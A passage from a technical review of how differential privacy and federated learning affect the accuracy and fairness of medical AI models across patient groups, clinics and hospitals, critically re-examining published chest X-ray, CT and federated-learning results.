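Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because Suriyakumar and colleagues also started from a network pretrained on photographs. Berrada and colleagues credit four training changes, the most important being a network designed to work without batch normalisation, a standard component that mixes information between the examples in a batch and is therefore incompatible with DP-SGD. They also used much larger batches, tuned the noise multiplier carefully and averaged the model's parameters during training.

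Berrada and colleagues divided MIMIC-CXR patients by age, sex and race, including combinations of the three, and subtracted each subgroup's AUROC from the overall AUROC. Over 20 training runs at ε = 8, these gaps were no larger on average than without DP for subgroups of any size, though results for small subgroups varied more in both directions. The pattern was similar on CheXpert and at smaller ε. They suggest that the large disparities in earlier work came from inaccurate private models and are not inherent in DP.

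They measured only AUROC, though, so their result does not rule out a wider gap in missed diagnoses. They also warn that a subgroup may need some minimum size for a private model to serve it as well as a non-private one.

### Harder diagnoses and older patients

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues in Aachen and Munich (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a much smaller network. They used 193,311 chest X-rays from University Hospital Aachen, which radiologists had labelled for eight diagnoses. They pretrained a network of 4.9 million parameters on MIMIC-CXR, then trained it on the Aachen data with DP-SGD. The table gives AUROC by group, and the last column is the difference between training without DP and training at ε = 0.29.

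| Group | Training images | No DP | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 | Points lost at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 153,502 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 83.1 | 6.6 |
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| Women | 52,843 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 6.2 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 | 7.1 |
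| 80 and over | 21,137 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 6.9 |

The smallest group, patients under 30, lost the least. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think this is because young patients' X-rays are easier to read. Older patients more often have several illnesses and find it harder to hold still or breathe in fully, so their images are less clear.

The team concluded that DP largely does not amplify discrimination by age or sex. The results for sex support this, but the conclusion is a little too favorable for age. The AUROC gap between the youngest and oldest patients was 3.5 points without DP and between 4.0 and 5.2 points at all six privacy levels they tested. This widening is modest, and some of it may be chance, since the reported spread around each AUROC is about 4 points.

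Performance also seemed to drop more for difficult diagnoses. At ε = 7.89, the loss ranged from 1.6 points for fluid around the right lung to 3.8 for congestion. Diagnoses that the ordinary model handled well tended to lose less (a correlation of 0.44), while the number of cases had almost no relationship with the loss (0.06). With only eight diagnoses, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the evidence on difficulty is suggestive at best.

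These values of ε cover one image, and the average patient had more than four, so the guarantee for a whole patient is weaker.

The same team tested private training without pretraining on 1,625 abdominal CT scans to detect pancreatic cancer. AUROC was 99.7 without DP, 99.3 at ε = 8, 95.6 at ε = 1.06 and 86.8 at ε = 0.29. Women made up 43% of the training patients. Their AUROC was 1.0 point below men's without DP and 3.2 points below at ε = 1.06. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, but the gap widened, as the theory of small datasets predicts. The team set δ at 0.001, about one divided by the number of training scans, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee than is usually recommended.

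### More than 800,000 chest X-rays

The largest study so far appeared in January 2026. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, used 805,603 chest X-rays to ask how much the starting point of private training matters. They compared three ways of pretraining the same network, which has 49 million parameters:

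- on labelled everyday photographs, from the ImageNet collection;
- with DINOv3, Meta's method for learning from everyday images without labels;
- on labelled X-rays from MIMIC-CXR.

They then trained each version with DP on five other collections, from Vietnam, the United States, Spain and Germany. The task was to recognise four conditions (collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia) and images with no finding. AUROC, averaged over the five labels, was as follows at ε below 1:

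| Collection | Training images | No DP | Pretrained on X-rays | Pretrained with DINOv3 | Pretrained on labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 15,000 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 86,524 | 77.7 | 74.4 | 63.1 | 61.0 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 88,480 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| CheXpert (US) | 128,355 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 153,537 | 88.8 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 74.1 |

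Pretraining on X-rays worked best in every case. On the Vietnamese images, a network pretrained on X-rays and then trained with DP had an AUROC 3.4 points lower than one trained without DP, while one pretrained on labelled photographs was 21.4 points lower. Some of that advantage comes from the public MIMIC-CXR images, from which the network had already learned to recognise the same five labels. DP doesn't protect the privacy of the patients in that dataset. A hospital can't use this approach for a disease that has no large public image collection.

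Private training also reduced performance more than Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest. In their results, models pretrained on X-rays lost between 3.5 and 5.6 points on PadChest, CheXpert and UKA-CXR compared with ordinary training, across all the privacy levels they tried. They write that these models stayed within about 1.5 to 3 points.

Pretraining on photographs may work better than this comparison suggests. On CheXpert, Berrada and colleagues' model lost 3.6 points at ε = 1 after pretraining on photographs, while the 2026 team's lost 14.3 at ε below 1. The two teams used different labels and test images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the 2026 team's batches of 128 images may have contributed to its larger loss, since Berrada and colleagues had found that much larger batches were one of the main things that made private training work.

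On PadChest, more training data narrowed the gap between private and ordinary models but did not close it. With DINOv3 pretraining and ε below 1, AUROC rose from 64.6 with a tenth of the training images to 75.6 with all of them. Without DP it rose from 84.3 to 89.5, so the gap shrank from 19.7 points to 13.9. Combining the training images from all five collections slightly improved ordinary models on four of them, but with X-ray pretraining and ε below 1, it made the private model worse on four of the five.

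### Sex and age gaps by starting point

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured subgroup gaps by sex and by age, using the age groups under 40, 40 to 70, and over 70. Each age gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served age groups. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC gap by sex, then by age, in percentage points at ε below 1.

| Collection | No DP | Pretrained on X-rays | Pretrained with DINOv3 | Pretrained on labelled photographs |
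|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 1.0 / 1.6 | 0.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 6.0 | 2.0 / 6.0 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 1.2 / 5.3 | 2.0 / 4.6 | 0.1 / 6.5 | 1.3 / 4.3 |
| PadChest | 0.7 / 3.3 | 0.7 / 4.6 | 2.1 / 9.0 | 0.9 / 7.2 |
| CheXpert | 0.3 / 5.1 | 0.7 / 6.6 | 1.0 / 4.3 | 1.3 / 6.6 |
| UKA-CXR | 0.3 / 4.0 | 0.3 / 3.5 | 0.9 / 3.5 | 0.6 / 2.3 |

The next table has the same layout, but for the equal opportunity difference, or the gap in sensitivity (the share of true cases detected).

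| Collection | No DP | Pretrained on X-rays | Pretrained with DINOv3 | Pretrained on labelled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.2 / 29.0 | 6.2 / 30.7 | 0.4 / 29.8 | 2.9 / 37.1 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 1.7 / 1.4 | 3.5 / 7.2 | 3.4 / 6.4 | 4.5 / 11.1 |
| PadChest | 2.4 / 0.1 | 4.3 / 0.8 | 2.3 / 14.3 | 3.4 / 1.8 |
| CheXpert | 2.7 / 6.8 | 3.2 / 9.5 | 2.8 / 12.4 | 0.9 / 7.5 |
| UKA-CXR | 0.7 / 3.7 | 1.2 / 3.8 | 0.5 / 1.9 | 0.9 / 1.3 |

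AUROC gaps by sex stayed small, at most 4.3 points at any privacy level. Age gaps were larger even without DP. Across the five collections and all three ranges of ε, the AUROC gap by age averaged 4.2 points after pretraining on X-rays, close to the 3.9 without DP, and about 6 points with the other two initializations.

Gaps between groups in AUROC and sensitivity sometimes moved in opposite directions, so checking only AUROC can miss a disparity. On ChestX-ray14, the model pretrained on X-rays had a slightly smaller AUROC gap by age than the ordinary model, but a larger sensitivity gap (7.2 points versus 1.4).

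### Do the conclusions hold?

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that DP does not create age gaps in sensitivity where none exist, but amplifies existing gaps when the model's initial weights suit the task poorly. Their PadChest results contradict the first claim. The model trained without DP had an age gap in sensitivity of 0.1 points. With DINOv3 pretraining and DP training, the gap was 14.3 points at ε below 1, 16.8 at ε between 1 and 3, and 19.5 at ε between 3 and 10.

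A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance in the test set. PadChest has 3,748 test images of patients under 40, the smallest age group. Few show disease (only 39 show an enlarged heart, for example), but a rough calculation from the case counts puts the margin of error on the gap at about 4 points. The noise added for privacy can't explain the gap alone either, because the gap grew as privacy became weaker. The starting point or the choice of threshold may matter more.

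ChestX-ray14 is a second counterexample, with a gap of 1.4 points without DP and up to 15.6 with it, after pretraining on labelled photographs.

They also report that DINOv3 consistently improves fairness compared with labelled photographs, especially for age. But across the 15 combinations of collection and privacy level, DINOv3 had a smaller AUROC gap by age in six, a larger one in eight, and the same gap in one. DINOv3 produced more accurate models, but these results don't show that it produced fairer ones.

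The Vietnamese collection can't support conclusions about age. Only 69 of its 3,000 test images show patients over 70, and of those only three show collapsed lung tissue and four show fluid around the lungs. Missing one more case of collapsed lung tissue would lower the group's average sensitivity by almost 7 points. The age gap in this collection was already 29 points without DP. The study also classifies 2,681 of the test images as showing patients under 40, a strangely high share for two hospitals. Images with no recorded age may have ended up in that group.

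Results by sex on the same collection come from the 1,254 test images for which sex was recorded. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues write that the sensitivity gap between men and women on these images never exceeded 3.8 points after pretraining on X-rays, but their results include a gap of 6.2 points.

Three features of the design add uncertainty to every gap:

- The error estimates come from resampling the test images, not from repeating the private training with fresh noise. Berrada and colleagues trained 20 models for each comparison.
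- The team picked each decision threshold on the test images themselves, so the sensitivity figures may be somewhat optimistic.
- There was one set of ordinary results for all three starting points. A difference from it may therefore reflect the change of pretraining as well as DP.

The team did not analyse race, and Berrada and colleagues compared racial groups only by AUROC. There is therefore little evidence on whether privately trained X-ray models miss more disease in patients of one race than another.

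The finding that holds up after these checks is that private models pretrained on X-rays were more accurate than the other private models and had age gaps closer to those of ordinary models. The evidence does not show that private training generally leaves sensitivity gaps unchanged.

### What lower sensitivity means for a patient

Suppose that 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray and 100 of them have pneumonia. The average sensitivity and false-positive rates that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured on the Vietnamese images at ε below 1 would give these results:

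| Model | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Chance that a patient the model clears is sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 13 | 108 | 1.7% |
| DP, pretrained on X-rays | 17 | 128 | 2.2% |
| DP, pretrained with DINOv3 | 26 | 221 | 3.6% |
| DP, pretrained on labelled photographs | 32 | 300 | 5.0% |

These are illustrative because the rates are averages over all five labels, including the one for no finding. The rates for pneumonia alone would differ.

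The consequences depend on how a hospital uses the model. If radiologists read every image and the model only sets the order, a patient it misses waits longer. If doctors rely on the model's answer when no radiologist is available, the patient may go home without antibiotics. Healthy patients it flags may have further scans they don't need.

With a sensitivity gap of 19.5 points, as in the worst PadChest result, the model would miss about 20 more of every 100 true cases in the worst-served age group than in the best-served one. The published gap does not identify which group is worst served, so a hospital would need the sensitivity for each group before it could warn its doctors.

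Suriyakumar and colleagues reject giving patients with unusual records less privacy to make models work better for them. They point to Black mothers in the United States, who already receive worse care, and argue that it is unethical to make such patients choose between a model that might reveal a past abortion and one that works less well for them.

### Other kinds of medical data

Chest X-rays may be a favourable case, because large public collections exist for pretraining. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. The examples below show how much performance varied by type of data, with ε in brackets. Most rows come from a single study.

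| Data | Measure | No DP | Stronger privacy | Weaker privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 90 | 84 (0.5) | 87 (7.9) |
| Abdominal CT | AUROC | 99.7 | 92 (0.5) | 99.3 (8) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90 | 82 (1) | 90 (10) |
| Photographs of skin | Accuracy | 69 | 43 (3) | 61 (10) |
| Tissue slides | Accuracy | 82 | 81 (2.9) | 78 (10) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99 | 88 (0.9) | 95 (7.5) |
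| Artificial health records | AUROC | 80 | 66 (1) | 68 (10) |
| Other tabular medical data | AUROC | 98 | 70 (1) | 92 (10) |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that DP works well for imaging such as X-ray and CT at ε of about 10, while skin, tissue and speech data are more sensitive to it because the datasets are smaller or more varied. The skin results fit that conclusion, since accuracy fell by 26 points at ε = 3. The speech results fit it partly, since accuracy fell by 11 points at ε = 0.9 but only 4 at ε = 7.5.

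In the tissue results, accuracy fell by one point at ε = 2.9 and by four at ε = 10, although the weaker privacy guarantee at ε = 10 requires less noise and should reduce accuracy less. Differences this small may just be variation between training runs. The rows are also only loosely comparable, because their tasks, measures and dataset sizes differ, and the study of tabular data did not use DP-SGD.

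Models trained on patient records lost a lot of performance at ε = 1, as they had in the early work on intensive care. One reason may be that public models pretrained on photographs can help with X-rays but not with tables of blood tests.

The review found only five studies that examined fairness under DP. They usually compared patients by age and sex, and one study of chest CT also covered race. In the speech study, DP harmed some age groups more than others. Three of the five have the same first author, Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh, who is also the last author of the review and led the 2026 X-ray study. The review leaves out work by Suriyakumar and Berrada, but much of the reassuring evidence still comes from one research group, and much of that uses the same hospital's X-rays. Most studies also looked at one characteristic at a time, so they could not detect a problem that affected only older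 women, for example.

### Artificial medical images

Hospitals could share artificial scans instead of a model trained on patients' scans. Other researchers could then train any model on the artificial scans. For this to serve every patient, the model that generates the scans has to reproduce rare diseases as well as common ones.

Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *Can Diffusion Models Generalize?*, tested this with diffusion models, the type of image generator described earlier for faces. They added artificial marks to some of the training images and checked whether the generator reproduced them. A generator that copied a mark exactly could also copy a patient's identifying features, breaching the patient's privacy, while one that never produced the mark would probably also leave out rare diseases, unusual medical devices and features of small ethnic groups. With naive training, the generator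 either copied the marks exactly or never produced them.

*A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the same test and reports that generators did not reproduce unique marks, but began to copy marks as they became more common and looked more natural. Leaving out a patient's unique feature helps protect that patient's privacy, but it also removes the feature from the artificial data. The paper recommends testing how well artificial images work for rare classes specifically, because an average over all images can hide a complete failure on them.

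These two papers attribute the problem to how diffusion models learn, not to DP. Adding DP would probably make rare features even harder to learn, and the little evidence on private medical generators shows a clear loss of quality. In a heart MRI study that Mohammadi and colleagues include, a standard measure of the distance between artificial and real images, where lower is better, rose from 15.4 without DP to 26.8 at ε = 10 and 29.8 at ε = 1. That measure covers all the images together and does not separate patient groups. To find out whether private artificial scans were good enough for its smaller patient groups, a hospital would have to train a diagnostic model on the scans and test it on real patients from each group.

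## Does federated learning serve underrepresented groups worse?

A small hospital rarely has enough patients to train a good model alone. Federated learning lets it train one with other hospitals without sharing its records, but the model may still work worse for its patients than for everyone else's. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "site fairness", equal performance across clients, from "group fairness", equal performance across demographic groups. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) further divides gaps between demographic groups into global gaps, measured over all clients' data together, and local gaps, measured within each client's own data.

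One kind of fairness can hold without the others. In these invented examples, two hospitals have 1,000 patients each:

| Patients | Model's accuracy | Hospital 1 / Hospital 2 | Group A / Group B overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from A and 100 from B at each hospital | 90% for A and 70% for B at both | 88% / 88% | 90% / 70% |
| 500 from A and 500 from B at each hospital | 90% for everyone at hospital 1, 70% for everyone at hospital 2 | 90% / 70% | 80% / 80% |
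| 900 from A and 100 from B at hospital 1, the reverse at hospital 2 | As in the row above | 90% / 70% | 88% / 72% |

In the last row, neither hospital would find a gap among its own patients. Group B still does 16 points worse overall, because most of its members go to the hospital where the model works badly.

### How much a small clinic counts

Servers usually weight each client's model by the client's number of records. Suppose nine hospitals hold 10,000 patient records each and a clinic holds 1,000. The clinic then supplies 1.1% of each update, and each hospital supplies 11%. Pooled training would give the clinic's patients the same 1.1%, so this weighting preserves the existing imbalance without adding to it. Equal weights would raise the clinic's share to 10%, but each of its patients would then count ten times as much as a hospital patient.

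The choice of weights affects a demographic group only if its share of patients differs between sites. For example, if a group makes up 60% of the clinic's patients and 1% of each hospital's, it supplies 1.6% of the update under size weighting and 6.9% under equal weighting.

Some federations split their data much more unevenly among clients. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, predicted in-hospital deaths using 12 care units in MIMIC-IV as clients. The emergency department had 78.7% of the stays, and the smallest unit had about 0.2%. In their second federation, made up of 49 separate US hospitals, the largest hospital had only 5.5%.

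### When clients' data differ

Clients usually take many training steps between averaging rounds. If each took a single step on all its records, the weighted average of their models would equal one step of pooled training. With many steps, each client's model moves towards what suits its own patients, and the average may not suit any client's patients. Researchers call this client drift.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two equally large clients, whose losses are 4.5θ² and 0.5(θ − 10)². The first client's best value is 0 and the second's is 10, but the first client's loss rises nine times as steeply. Pooled training settles at θ = 1, where the losses are 4.5 and 40.5. If each client trains to its own best value in every round, the server's average is always 5, where the losses are 112.5 and 12.5. The total loss rises from 45 to 125, even though both clients have the same weight.

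In the care-unit federation, the emergency department took more than 1,500 local steps per round, while the smallest unit would have taken about six. Plain federated averaging peaked after about seven of the 50 rounds, and by the last round its AUROC had fallen by 0.084. Another algorithm, SCAFFOLD, corrects each client's steps by an estimate of how far its gradient departs from the average. With the best round chosen for each method, the AUROC was 0.886 for SCAFFOLD, 0.874 for plain averaging and 0.888 for pooled training. Across the 49 hospitals, it was 0.819 for SCAFFOLD, 0.813 for plain averaging and 0.818 for pooled training, so federated and pooled training performed almost equally well there. These AUROCs are for all patients in a federation combined.

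Drift may damage a model less than its accuracy suggests. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten clients that held very different mixtures of the ten classes. The averaged model got 43% of images right overall but none of the cats or deer. For each class, the researchers looked for a "circuit", a small part of the network that is enough to recognise the class. The overlap between clients' circuits, where 1 means identical, fell from about 0.80 when the clients had similar data to 0.45 when their data were very different. Yet the averaged model contained circuits that labelled every cat and deer correctly.

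That last result is weaker than it sounds, since a circuit that answered "cat" to every image would also score 100% on cats. Better evidence comes from the final layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. A new final layer trained on the same features did much better than the original, and retraining only that layer on 20 images per class restored part of the lost accuracy. The features for the failed classes had apparently survived averaging, but the final layer no longer used them properly. However, the experiment used classes of photographs rather than patient groups, and it did not test whether a clinic could repair a model for its patients with as little data and retraining.

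### What a federation adds

Federation can also help underrepresented groups by letting a model learn from patients whom no single centre has in large numbers. Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, used surgical records from two Florida hospitals. The training data had 5,474 African American patients in Gainesville (14%) and 5,158 in Jacksonville (35%), so federation roughly doubled the number that each hospital's model could learn from.

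The federated model matched the pooled one in AUROC on eight of nine complications at both hospitals. On the ninth, long stays in intensive care, its AUROC was slightly higher in Gainesville (0.90 against 0.89) and slightly lower in Jacksonville (0.87 against 0.89). Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was lower than the pooled model's for most complications in Jacksonville, the smaller hospital. Differences by sex, race and age followed similar patterns in the pooled and federated models. Federated models did about as well as the best local ones, so federated learning added little at these hospitals, which each had more than 18,000 training operations.

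Smaller hospitals gained more from federated learning in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), which compared local and federated models for 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federation raised AUROC by an average of 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest, but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The statistically significant gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

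*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) reports that 24 of 25 centres in England did better with a federated model adapted to each centre than with their own local models. Centres with weaker local models gained more (the correlation between local score and gain was −0.74). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because the gain is the federated score minus the local score, so a local score that is low by chance makes the gain look larger. Both studies measured gains per hospital, and a hospital's average can hide a group that the model serves badly, as the first invented example shows.

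### Gaps that spread between clients

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, tested whether federation makes group gaps worse. Their clients were the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, each with 1,000 training records from the census, so size weighting played no part. They also split a collection of celebrity photographs at random among clients. The table gives the equalised odds difference, averaged over the clients' own test data, where 0 means no gap:

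| Task and groups | Each client alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age in photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

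Chang and Shokri emphasise the first row, where federation widened the gap by 35%. But more than half of that increase also appeared when the data were pooled, and the rest is smaller than the spread between pooled runs. Federation narrowed all four gaps in health coverage and employment, by about as much as pooling did. The photographs are the clearest case of harm from federation itself. The results therefore support the general warning in the paper's title on two of the four tasks.

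The explanation of how a gap spreads is more convincing. On the income task, states whose own models had large gaps got a fairer model by joining, while states with small gaps got a less fair one. Local training in the most biased states made the model rely more on sex or race through a small number of parameters, about 6% in some experiments, and averaging spread this change to all participants. Shrinking those parameters reduced the gap to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by 0.6%, while enlarging them raised the gap to 0.96.

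A developer's choice among similarly accurate models can also affect how differently a system treats men and women. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026), in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*, trained 400 federated models for each set-up, varying the random starting point, the number of rounds and how many clients took part. They took 50 models with nearly the same overall accuracy (within 0.4 or 0.8 percentage points of a baseline, depending on the dataset) and measured how often each predicted a given outcome for men and for women. The difference between the sexes varied across models and clients, and the difference for individual clients often didn't match the overall one.

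On Dutch census data, the fairest model for a client was usually almost as accurate as the most accurate one, though for one of five clients it was the least accurate. On US income data, the researchers could not find models that were equally good for 90% of the clients, even when they allowed differences of four points. A server that reports one average accuracy and sends out one model therefore chooses for its clients without showing them the alternatives.

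### The FairFedMed benchmark

FairFedMed is a medical image dataset for measuring performance gaps between groups in federated models. The main part contains retinal images for detecting glaucoma, taken from 16,681 patients of one US eye hospital. Li, Wen and colleagues divided the patients into three simulated sites with slightly different demographic mixes. About 77% of the patients are White, 15% are Black and 8% are Asian. Of all patients, 3.7% are Hispanic. The second part uses 10,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 10,000 from MIMIC-CXR to represent two hospitals.

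On flat images of the retina, plain federated averaging reached an AUROC of about 62 (out of 100) for Hispanic patients at two sites, compared with 73 and 78 for other patients. But each site had only about 40 Hispanic patients to test on, so the margin of error is roughly 17 points. Results for the smallest groups in this benchmark are mostly noise. With three-dimensional scans, for example, one method scored 67 for Hispanic patients at one site and 99 at another.

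The team's own method, FairLoRA, starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and leaves it unchanged apart from small corrections to its weights. The correction for a patient in group g is

$$\Delta W_g = U\,S_g\,V$$

All groups share the matrices U and V, which determine the kinds of change the correction can make. S_g holds a short list of strengths (12 in one version) used only for group g. Training on a Black patient's scan updates U, V and the strengths for Black patients, and the server averages each part across sites. A small group can reuse what the model learned from everyone, so its own data has to set only a few numbers.

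FairLoRA was more accurate than the other methods, but it didn't always narrow the gaps between groups. On three-dimensional eye scans at two sites, AUROC rose from about 72 with federated averaging to between 78 and 79 with FairLoRA for Black patients, and from about 74 to between 82 and 83 for White patients. The gap between them grew from about 2 points to 4. On the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, the gap was 3.3 points with FairLoRA, compared with 10.8 with PromptFL, a competing method. Training FairLoRA across sites rather than at each site alone raised AUROC by 1 to 3 points, both overall and for racial groups.

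### Methods that favour the worst-served clients

In a review of 38 healthcare studies, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, half dealt with fairness between clients. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, compare the main methods. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) concentrates on the client with the highest loss. Another method, q-FFL, minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i}{q+1}\,f_i^{\,q+1}$$

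where r_i is client i's share of the records and f_i its loss. The gradient of each term is r_i f_i^q times the client's own gradient, so clients with high losses count for more. Suppose the clinic's loss is 2 and each of the nine hospitals' is 0.5. The clinic's share of the weight is 1.1% at q = 0, 4.3% at q = 1, 15% at q = 2 and 42% at q = 3. FairLoss and FairGrad instead add a penalty for differences between clients, in their losses or in their gradients.

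In a test with 100 clients, very uneven data and 100 classes of photographs, plain averaging reached 67.0% accuracy. AFL reached 57.5% and made clients' accuracies much more unequal, with a variance of 4.94 compared with 0.88 for plain averaging. The q-FFL results were close to those of plain averaging. The exact version of FairGrad did best, at 69.2% with a variance of 0.79.

All of these methods use each client's average loss, so they change nothing if two hospitals have the same average loss but the model does badly on group B at both. Fixing that problem requires the server or the clients to have information about groups. FedFACT gives each client its own classifier and adjusts the penalty for each kind of mistake by group and client until both the global and local gaps between groups fall below chosen limits.

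### What an update can reveal

Clients compute their updates from their records, and sometimes the records can be recovered from the updates. For example, if a layer computes y = w·x + b from a patient's data x, the gradient for the weights w is (dL/dy)·x and the gradient for b is dL/dy, so dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If an 83-year-old patient has a creatinine level of 2.1 and the gradient for b is 0.5, the weight gradients are 41.5 and 1.05, and anyone who sees all three gradients can calculate the patient's age and creatinine level.

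With several patients in a batch, this division gives only a mixture of their data. Researchers have since found ways to separate the patients' data, exactly in some networks, and to attack clients that take several local steps. The joint briefing by the Spanish data protection agency, AEPD, and its EU counterpart also warns that attackers can use updates for membership inference. Small clinics are probably more exposed, since fewer patients contribute to each update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but it also makes it harder for the server to notice when the model serves a client badly.

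### Adding differential privacy

In a federation, DP can protect each patient or each hospital. For patient-level protection, suppose every client runs DP-SGD with 1% of its patients in each batch and the same noise multiplier and number of steps. Every client then gets the same ε, but a hospital's batch has 100 patients and the clinic's has 10. The hospital and the clinic add the same amount of noise, so the clinic's noise is ten times as large relative to what the patients in its batch can contribute.

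Hospital-level protection applies the clipping limit S to each hospital's whole update. If all hospitals take part in all 100 rounds, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise multiplier has to be about 6, however many hospitals there are:

| Clients that agree on a change | Their largest possible push per round | Noise in that direction | Noise relative to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1S | 6S | 600% |
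| 10 | 10S | 6S | 60% |
| 314 | 314S | 6S | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 5,000S | 6S | 0.12% |

Ten hospitals therefore cannot quickly outweigh the noise, but thousands of phones can. The first row matters most for underrepresented groups. Over 100 rounds, one hospital's updates add up to at most 100S, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 60S. If only one hospital treats a certain community, its total contribution to what the model learns about those patients stays within two standard deviations of the noise. Adding more hospitals doesn't help, because the privacy guarantee is meant to hide any single hospital's contribution.

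Results from real hospitals roughly fit this arithmetic. According to Tertulino and colleagues, Pfohl and colleagues found strong privacy guarantees harder to obtain in a federation of 31 hospitals, while Kerkouche and colleagues lost only a moderate amount of AUROC with 314. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a federated model trained with DP on heart data that matched or beat the local models at four of five clients. But a comparison with local models is a poor measure of how much DP reduces performance, because the benefit of extra data can hide the loss.

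The best-known test of whether private federated learning works worse for some users than others used the kind of data found on phones, not in hospitals. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a next-word model on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round and user-level DP. The private models and the ordinary one had similar overall accuracy, a little over 18%, but the private ones predicted a smaller range of words. Compared with the ordinary model, they were less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, about as accurate for users with larger vocabularies, and much more accurate for users with very small ones. Many users in the last group wrote mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that is easy to predict.

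They attribute the loss to clipping and noise, as with the rare digits, because users with more varied language send larger updates. They write in their summary that users with bigger vocabularies lose out, but this doesn't match the result for the largest vocabularies. The noise was also too small to provide meaningful privacy. With a clipping bound of S = 10 and 100 users, noise of 0.001 on the average update implies a noise multiplier of 0.01, which is 80 times smaller than in their digit experiment.

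## Which remedies narrow the gap, and what do they cost?

When private training harms one group more than another, a developer can change the data, the training algorithm, the training objective or the privacy method. Tuning for private training and pretraining on similar public data also help, but neither reliably closes the gap. Many remedies aimed at the gap itself require the developer to know each person's group, and some weaken privacy for the people they are meant to help.

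### More records from the small group

Collecting more data works well when the problem is that a group has too few examples. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, trained with DP-SGD on handwritten digits, once with all 5,851 images of the digit 8 and once with 500. Compared with training without DP, accuracy on the 8s fell by 7 percentage points with all the images and by 68 with 500, at nearly the same ε.

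Extra records reduce error more under DP than without it. Suppose a hospital publishes the share of a group that its model flags, with ε = 0.1, and the true share is about half. The noise formula in Watson (2026), *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, gives a DP error of about 14 percentage points for a group of 100 people and 0.14 points for a group of 10,000. Sampling error is 5 points for the smaller group and 0.5 points for the larger one. Making a group 100 times larger therefore divides the DP error by 100 and the sampling error by only 10.

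Adding records from the smaller group won't narrow the gap if the larger group is losing more accuracy. In the 1994 income data, men outnumber women two to one, yet Xu and colleagues found that DP-SGD lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for men and 2.8 for women. Men also lost more in a sample with 14,000 of each. In Dutch census data, group size did affect which sex lost more. With about 30,000 of each, men lost 15 points and women 5, but when the researchers cut the number of women to 10,000, women lost 24 and men 9. Yao and Juarez conclude that the dataset and its underlying population play the decisive role, although most proposed remedies change only the clipping.

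### Why copying records breaks the accounting

A developer who can't collect more records may copy the existing ones or multiply the small group's losses by a weight. Neither works with standard DP-SGD. Five copies of a patient's record can move the sum of gradients by up to 5S, but the privacy calculation assumes at most S, so the patient's ε can be five times as high. Weighting the loss does little for gradients already longer than S, because clipping cuts them back to S, and applying the weight after clipping makes them exceed S.

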